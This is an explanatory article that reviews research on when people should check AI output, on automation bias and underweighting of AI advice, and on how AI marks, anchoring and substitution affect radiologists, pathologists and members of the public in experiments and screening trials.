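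Often the user has no answer to compare with the AI's, only an output and a choice about whether to spend time checking it. Checking pays when:

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

The catch rate is the share of errors that the check finds, and the loss is what an undetected error costs. Suppose an undetected error costs 60 minutes of later work, and a two-minute check finds 90% of errors. For 1,000 outputs, three different error rates give these results:

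| Error rate | 10% | 3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the outputs | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Minutes spent if the user checks everything | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Minutes of later work that checking saves | 5,400 | 1,620 | 540 |
| Does checking pay? | Yes | No | No |
| Errors that get through if the user does what pays | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The AI with a 1% error rate is ten times as reliable as the one with a 10% error rate, but the same number of errors gets through because the user has sensibly stopped checking. At 3%, just below the break-even point of 3.7%, three times as many get through. The user still saves time, since checking and later work take a total of 2,600 minutes at an error rate of 10%, 1,800 at 3% and 600 at 1%. But someone who only receives the finished work, such as a client or a court, doesn't benefit from the time saved and may see more errors.

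Sixty minutes is far too low an estimate of the loss from an undetected error in much professional work. If the loss is ten hours, the break-even error rate falls to 0.37%, and the user should check every output even when only 1% are wrong. The side that hired Hancock lost his whole declaration because of his false references. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, so he should have checked them under almost any assumption about GPT-4o's error rate. The calculation also depends on whose loss the user counts. A busy clinician who considers only the time needed to fix a mistake will check less than the patient would want.

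People who search images tend to miss targets that rarely appear, so users may catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves and errors become rarer. An attacker can also put a falsehood where users have stopped looking, and the average error rate is then of little use to them.

Users also have to estimate the error rate from experience, which takes more checking than most people would guess. An AI with a 10% error rate will still give 30 right answers in a row about 4% of the time. A single right answer is hardly evidence of a lower error rate, because such an AI gives one nine times out of ten.

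### What academic researchers check

Real users seem to weigh benefits against drawbacks, though using much rougher estimates. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers (11 PhD students and five postdocs) use LLMs for tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. Each worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. They learned only afterwards that the study was about verification, so they had no reason to check more than usual.

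Nine of the 16 said they did not trust LLMs but used them because they were useful. Distrust did not always lead to checking. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further, usually because the detail did not matter for the task. One saw that the LLM had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that handles images, and moved on. The same researcher did check the summary's claims about the dataset, which was the point of the task. This is more or less consistent with the formula.

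Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. That saves effort on material they will never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Checking later can also miss errors that lead users to exclude a source. One researcher discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. A final check of the references would not catch this mistake, since the paper would not be among them.

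Another participant, a researcher, was suspicious of a quotation and looked it up. The LLM had joined parts of two separate sentences, but both parts were in the source. The researcher concluded that the quotation was correct and did not check the next two. Even a perfect quotation would have been weak evidence that the others were accurate.

Checking also depended on what participants already knew. A mismatch with prior knowledge often prompted them to open the source, but people new to a topic often did not verify at all. Deferring makes sense for a newcomer under the first formula, because h is low. Under the second, a newcomer may take longer to check an answer and still catch fewer errors. So the people least able to notice a false answer can also have the weakest incentive to look for one.

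The study is too small to show how common any of these habits are, and it did not measure how many false statements participants accepted. Thinking aloud also reveals deliberate choices better than automatic ones, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see most quick decisions not to verify.

### Is it really a bias towards automation?

If deferring is often reasonable, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for what the experiments found. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. Physicians who receive a false laboratory result also make worse diagnoses, and we would not attribute their errors to bias.

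One of the errors planted in the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan shows why the objection is plausible. The patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. According to *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), the AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians had never received. A physician who believed the test existed had a real reason to reconsider, whoever reported it.

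A controlled experiment could show whether AI advice misleads people more than the same advice from a person. Researchers would present false suggestions to some participants as an AI's and the same suggestions, word for word, to others as a human colleague's. They would tell both groups the same thing about the adviser's past accuracy, and a third group would work without advice. If the two advised groups lost the same amount of accuracy compared with the third, the effect would belong to advice in general. Any extra loss in the AI group would be automation bias in the strict sense.

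The experiment by Gaube and colleagues came close to this, and it found similar results for advice from an AI and from a colleague, which supports the objection. Skitka's flight simulator experiment is harder to explain this way, because her participants followed the aid over gauges they knew were more reliable. A human co-pilot might still have misled them just as often, but the experiment did not include one.

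Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI should help if they defer to machines in particular, but if they defer to any plausible advice, they need a habit of checking it whatever its source. The harm to the patient is the same in both cases. An AI can cause more harm overall than a colleague with the same error rate, because one model may give the same false answer to thousands of users.

### Giving the AI too little weight

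Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite failure in a large experiment on chest X-rays that predates the widespread clinical use of LLMs. They hired 180 professional radiologists to read cases from a set of 324, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality and sometimes without. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the correct answers.

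The AI was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its estimates reduced the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer per case. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their errors by about 5%. This suggests that the radiologists could contribute something the AI lacked.

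To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence according to Bayes' rule. Such a reader starts from the odds implied by their own reading and multiplies them by the strength of the new evidence in the AI's estimate. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

log-odds with AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds from own reading)

For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1. The radiologists gave their own readings a weight of about 1.1, which is close to ideal, but gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.29. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's estimate should make the odds ten times higher. The ideal reader would move to 71%. A radiologist who gave the AI a weight of 0.29 and got everything else right would move only to about 33%.

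Underweighting the AI's estimate cannot explain all the results, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still benefits. The radiologists also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray and often reflected what they had already seen, so they partly counted the same evidence twice. AI assistance therefore helped when a radiologist was unsure, but reduced accuracy when the radiologist was already nearly certain that nothing was wrong. It also helped when the AI was confident and hurt when its estimate was in the middle of the range.

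These results are compatible with those on automation bias, because a person can give an AI too little weight on average and still abandon a right answer because of it in a particular case. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one of these errors and worsen the other. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem.

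### Would the AI do better alone?

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, it is usually best to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields published between 2020 and mid-2023, found a similar pattern for tasks where the AI is stronger. Across all the experiments, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

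The average hides a sharp split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
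| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the errors were independent, people who settled every disagreement correctly would have reached 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The actual participants got most of the available gain on the birds but did worse than the AI on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI.

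Too much deference cannot explain the result for the reviews, because someone who always copied the AI would have scored 73%. A person who has the final say and scores below the AI must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, so on tasks where the AI is stronger, the typical loss comes from ignoring good advice, even though the same people also accept some bad advice.

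Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in an update covering generative AI, which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments tested the AI alone. The results also vary enormously between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

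In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a cognitive task, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some medical workflows by 2030. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. They attribute this to physicians' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skills through disuse.

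The argument about averages is sound within limits, but it depends heavily on the word "consistently". An AI can be better than physicians overall but worse on a recognisable type of case, where a physician's correction would still help. Medical Economics also notes that two of the essay's authors have business interests in medical AI, and that the essay concedes most of the evidence comes from simulations.

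Most of the replies to the essay are about something other than accuracy. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI to master the difficult step of turning a messy case into a clear medical problem, but thinks the essay neglects what physicians do beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments. The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes. That is a good reason to keep a physician in charge, but it doesn't show that the physician will catch the AI's errors.

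Dividing the work between AI and experts is a possible compromise. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the physician Eric Topol called for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial announced by RSNA (2025). In the 2026 meta-analysis, division of labour was associated with better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments. But when the AI handles cases alone, no one catches its errors. For the AI in the first example, that means 50 errors in 1,000 cases, which an expert who settled every disagreement correctly would reduce to 10.

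## How AI output changes where experts look

An expert can settle a disagreement with an AI only after noticing it, and an error of omission usually gives no sign of one. When software fails to mark a tumour on a mammogram, it can mislead the radiologist without presenting any argument. The radiologist may search the image a little less or take a faint shadow less seriously, and so not report the tumour.

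Radiologists also miss cancers when they work without AI. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of these misses to incomplete search, in which the radiologist never looks directly at the area around the cancer. In the rest, the radiologist looks at the right place but doesn't recognise the cancer or decides it is harmless. AI could plausibly make either kind of miss more common.

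### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with Lunit, a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both rounds. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

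Lunit's errors were accidental, but the researchers picked cases to include many of them. Lunit had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had also marked something on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

Without AI, the readers found a median of 71% (ten) of the 14 cancers that the AI missed. With AI, they found a median of 39% (five or six).

The readers did better with AI than without it on the 14 cases where it had marked healthy tissue. Their median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of what AI flags. But the readers may have been deferring to the AI here as well. Lunit displayed every region that scored 10 or more out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance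 on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman for further tests when they read without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment differed from ordinary screening. Two thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The readers were also far more suspicious than they would be at work. Without seeing the AI's marks, a typical reader wanted to recall 11 of the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked.

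Every reader also read the cases without AI first. People who see difficult cases a second time may call back fewer women whether or not they have AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. The readers had limited experience with AI, so they had little chance to learn where it fails or to get used to it being right.

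### Looking less or deciding differently

For cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it amounts to less than one pause over a 25-second reading. That seems too small to explain why readers using AI missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone. The missing pause could still matter if it would have fallen on the tumour, but an average rate can't show where pauses fell.

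Taib and colleagues also report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd, because someone reading the image can't tell an unmarked cancer from an unmarked healthy breast without finding the cancer. The experiment included only six unmarked healthy cases, so it may have been too small to detect a change in gaze for them.

Readers probably also saw some of the tumours but judged them less suspicious because the AI had left them unmarked. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides some support for this. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read 758 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with software from the same company. Half of the women had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and two of the three decided through discussion whether to recall the woman.

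With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. In their individual readings, they withdrew 168 earlier flags and added only six. They had originally rated 161 of those 168 mammograms at 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they rarely changed their minds about anything they had rated 4 or 5.

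The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists had moved towards its balance between missed cancers and false alarms. They seem to have changed how much evidence they required before flagging a case. They may also have searched less, since the average reading took 13 seconds with AI and 21 without. The rounds were in the same order as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, so repetition may explain some of the change here too.

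### When a narrower search helps

In another eye-tracking experiment, AI improved radiologists' performance, although they looked at less of each breast. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists from ten institutions, with a median of 12 years' experience, read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists used Transpara, another commercial system.

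The researchers' main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. The AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant. The radiologists spent about the same time on each case with AI, but the time they spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, and the share of the breast that their gaze covered fell from 11.1% to 9.5%.

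This shift helps when the AI has marked the tumour, because the extra second goes to the right place. When the tumour is somewhere else, it lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. The overall effect on sensitivity depends on how often each happens:

change in sensitivity = (share of cancers marked × gain on marked cancers) − (share unmarked × loss on unmarked cancers)

Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points on unmarked cancers, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, readers need to gain 3.6 points on the marked ones to break even. If it marks 65%, as in the cases Taib and colleagues selected, they need to gain about 17 points. The same software can therefore appear to help or harm the same readers, depending on how many of the AI's misses the researchers include.

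AI marks on an image can lead experts to search more of it. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the share of the lungs the radiologists looked at rose by about 10 percentage points, and they took almost five seconds longer.

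On 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 66.7% without AI to 16.7% with it, while the other two improved slightly. That radiologist was by far the fastest of the three and went along with the AI most often. With three readers and 12 lesions, this is only weak evidence that some people are much more vulnerable than others.

### Rare targets and reliable machines

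People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did. A leading explanation, according to Kunar, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

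The effect seems to apply to experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases they read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 inserted cancers. Later, six of these radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

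By sorting cases, AI can make cancers even rarer in part of a radiologist's workload. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). The AI classified 57% of the examinations as normal. Doctors found cancer in about one in 5,800 of these, compared with one in 70 of the others. A quick look at a mammogram the AI has labelled normal can therefore be a sensible use of time, but it is a poor safeguard for the few women whose cancer the AI has missed.

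In an editorial on the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, Wolfe asked whether radiologists would behave as if cancer were much more common once AI had shortened their list. If 0.4% of women screened have cancer, removing half of the exams raises the rate among the rest only to 0.8%. An experiment in which half of the women have cancer can't test how radiologists respond to that change.

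The prevalence effect also makes it hard to say whether the 32-point drop that Taib and colleagues found overstates or understates the drop in ordinary screening. Radiologists at work would probably find fewer of the cancers the AI misses even without AI, so they would have fewer correct findings to lose. But Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found that in an artificial search task, simple computer marks harmed detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare.

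An older explanation is complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system loosely because they trust it. The prevalence effect occurs even without a machine. The two are hard to separate in screening, because a cancer that a good AI misses is rare and also follows a long run of correct output. Taib's readers had little experience with AI, so years of watching it succeed cannot explain their results. Radiologists who use AI every day might do worse.

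Complacency may begin before the AI has shown anything. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image in their first search when they knew that computer marks would follow. They may have expected the marks to show them anything they missed.

In an editorial on Taib's results, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Performance can shift in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in a trial deployment of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the new cases differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold at which the AI flags a case.

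### What screening programmes report

The best evidence from actual screening favours AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI marked suspicious findings and helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. The numbers given below for cancers found at screening are estimates from the reported sensitivity.

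| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial showed that the rate was not meaningfully worse but did not establish that it was better. About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity came from the roughly 76 additional cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

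These results don't rule out that AI-supported screening misses many more of the cancers that the AI fails to detect. The number of interval cancers would fall from 93 to 82 if AI-supported screening caught 11 cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers and lost none. It would also fall to 82 if AI-supported screening caught 40 such cancers but lost 29 that two unaided radiologists would have found. The trial compares totals, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

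The AI in MASAI also affected how many radiologists read each examination. It scored examinations from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 got two readers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. In the Norwegian data that this study analysed, the version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which they had not found. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of these interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Some may not have been visible at screening, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

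Results from other programmes are mixed. Emily Ambinder and colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls with AI in a US setting where one radiologist reads each mammogram (Allegretto, *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*). In another study, AI mainly helped general radiologists and made no significant difference to breast specialists' detection rate (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

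To measure errors of omission directly, a screening programme could run the AI on every mammogram but show its output to radiologists for only a random half. Researchers could then compare how many cancers the radiologists found in each half among the mammograms that the AI classified as normal. The German study came close, because the AI classified every examination and radiologists generally saw the result only if they used its software. But the radiologists chose which software to use, sometimes after seeing the AI's classification in their worklist. Some of the study's authors also work for Vara, which makes the AI.

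After adjustment for these choices, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. Part of the gain came from alerts that appeared when radiologists had cleared a case the AI rated highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Among the examinations the AI classified as normal, however, radiologists who used its software found 20 cancers in 154,891, while those who did not found 25 in 107,164. At the second group's rate, the first group would have found about 36. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 20, and it could also have arisen from how radiologists chose which software to use. With the AI software, they spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations and 30 seconds on those the AI had left unclassified, though normal mammograms are also easier to read.

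Even if the AI's "normal" label caused all 16 of the missing diagnoses, the 204 cancers found through the alerts would far outnumber them. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no radiologist had looked at the examinations labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% they observed. A programme could therefore stop catching the cancers that the AI wrongly labels normal, and its average detection rate would barely change.

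## What happens when the AI answer comes before the user's own judgment

The radiologists in the screening experiments could see the AI's marks while they were still examining the mammogram, so the marks could affect their judgment as they formed it. A diagnosis, a number or a paragraph of advice from an AI can do the same in two ways. One is anchoring, where the user still makes a judgment, but seeing the AI's answer first moves that judgment closer to it. The other is substitution, where the user adopts the AI's answer without forming a judgment.

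### Telling anchoring from substitution

The two are easiest to tell apart when the answer is a number. Suppose a pathologist who would put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 20% first sees an AI's estimate of 40%. An anchored pathologist might say 28%, while one who substitutes says 40%. Researchers describe the pull with a weight, w:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

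A weight of 0 means the user ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the user copied it. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every user moved halfway to the AI's answer, or that half of them copied it and the rest ignored it, so researchers have to look at individual answers to tell which happened.

A yes-or-no answer can't fall partway between the user's view and the AI's, so evidence that users are substituting the AI's answer for their own judgment has to be indirect. If they are, their accuracy would depend mostly on the AI's accuracy and very little on their own skill. They would also answer questions they know nothing about, and feel as confident when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

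Giving some weight to an AI's estimate isn't proof of anchoring, because someone who sensibly combines two estimates also moves towards the AI's. The better test is to give people the same information in different orders. The order shouldn't change a sensible user's final answer, so answers that are closer to whatever came first are a sign of anchoring.

### Pathologists who estimated twice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first made their estimates without AI and, two weeks later, assessed the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a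 ten-second time limit. The AI was a real model, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA sequencing. In the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of the 560. So the AI made estimates more accurate on average, but slightly more of the switches that could change a patient's test were wrong than right.

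The 7% isn't comparable to the 54% of right diagnoses that participants abandoned in the ear study. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including those where a harmful reversal was impossible because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The figure would be higher if they had divided only by the number of right estimates that were followed by wrong advice. But as in the ear study, some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI.

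Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence is stronger that participants relied on the AI more when rushed. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. More experienced participants relied on it less.

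To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a version of the formula above to all 560 estimates. The participants' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44, well above the 0.3 or so that people typically give another person's advice. The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect, but it is weak evidence of anchoring in the strict sense, because every participant estimated alone first and the order never varied.

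The weight may also be too high. Participants who ignored the AI would still have given somewhat different estimates the second time. Because the AI analysed the same images, its predictions would help to predict those second estimates even if no participant had looked at the AI's predictions. The experiment could not correct for this because it had no group that made its second estimates without AI.

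### Changing the order

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own judgment. The study recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public had to tell melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) from harmless moles, while the physicians had to name up to three possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 images. The AI was wrong on two of them for the public and on two or three for the physicians.

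The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group answered, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. The other answered with the AI's suggestion in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Both groups therefore looked at each image twice and had received the same information by the end.

Whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's answer made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Members of the public who decided first were 0.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the AI's answer first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), while physicians who decided first were 2 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0). When participants who had seen the answer first reconsidered without it, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points for the public and about 2 points for physicians. An answer users have seen apparently keeps most of its influence after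 it is hidden.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Among members of the public, the share who were deferential was an average of 8.4 points higher when they saw the AI's answer before deciding rather than after. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received explanations written by an LLM. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between participants. For that group of physicians, the adjusted estimate was a 12-point increase, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 29 points higher.

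The published version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), Xu says that people who saw the AI's recommendation first tended to defer to it more, and that this was visible "even among physicians". That fairly describes the direction of the results, but the figures in the 2025 paper are too uncertain to establish an effect in physicians.

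The measure of deference also works badly for a task this hard. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who never looked at the AI would get two images in a row wrong 78% of the time and be counted as deferential. Because accuracy was already so low, it had little room to fall. The finding that wrong AI suggestions hardly changed it is therefore weak evidence of the resilience that Xu and colleagues infer.

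### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Substitution shows up more clearly in experiments on the general public, where people could consult a chatbot before giving any answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 participants, recruited through a university laboratory and online. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which prompts quick wrong answers. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

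Participants with AI could ask GPT-4o about any puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first experiment, participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the paper's summary). They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

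Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, the 79.8% figure overstates how many people gave up their own judgment. The AI's wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give, and participants without AI were wrong 54% of the time. Many who followed the false advice would probably have made the same mistake alone.

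The average loss understates the harm to people who consulted the AI, because the AI couldn't mislead anyone who didn't open it. If the whole loss fell on the 53% of puzzles where participants consulted a faulty AI, the loss on those puzzles was about 27 points. This figure is rough because the people who asked for help may already have been weaker at puzzles.

Other results point to substitution. Participants with AI were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the advice available to them was false. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of false answers grew. But they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, so at least some of them were thinking about what they read.

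The most reflective participants did better, but not always because they judged the AI's answers better. In the first experiment, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow false advice after consulting the AI. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the AI less often and got more puzzles right when it was wrong, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its false answers. In the second experiment, neither trait predicted whether people followed the AI's advice.

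That experiment also gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time, but followed false advice about as often (72% against 75%). Time pressure had also made the pathologists less accurate without making them accept false advice more often.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the false AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half. They also followed slightly more of the right AI answers, so they were better at telling right answers from false ones, not just more distrustful.

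Pay and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from a faulty AI, because they also made people more accurate without AI. On one puzzle without AI, 64.2% of participants with pay and feedback were right, compared with 42.4% of the control group. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. False advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the group with pay and feedback and by about 12 in the control group.

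### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who would not have answered without the AI has no judgment for it to anchor. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often AI advice leads such people to give an answer. Their five experiments, with 3,132 members of the public, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the LLM they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

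In one experiment, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. The smallest drop in any of the experiments was from 17% to 1%. Across the experiments, participants who weren't paid for accuracy got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

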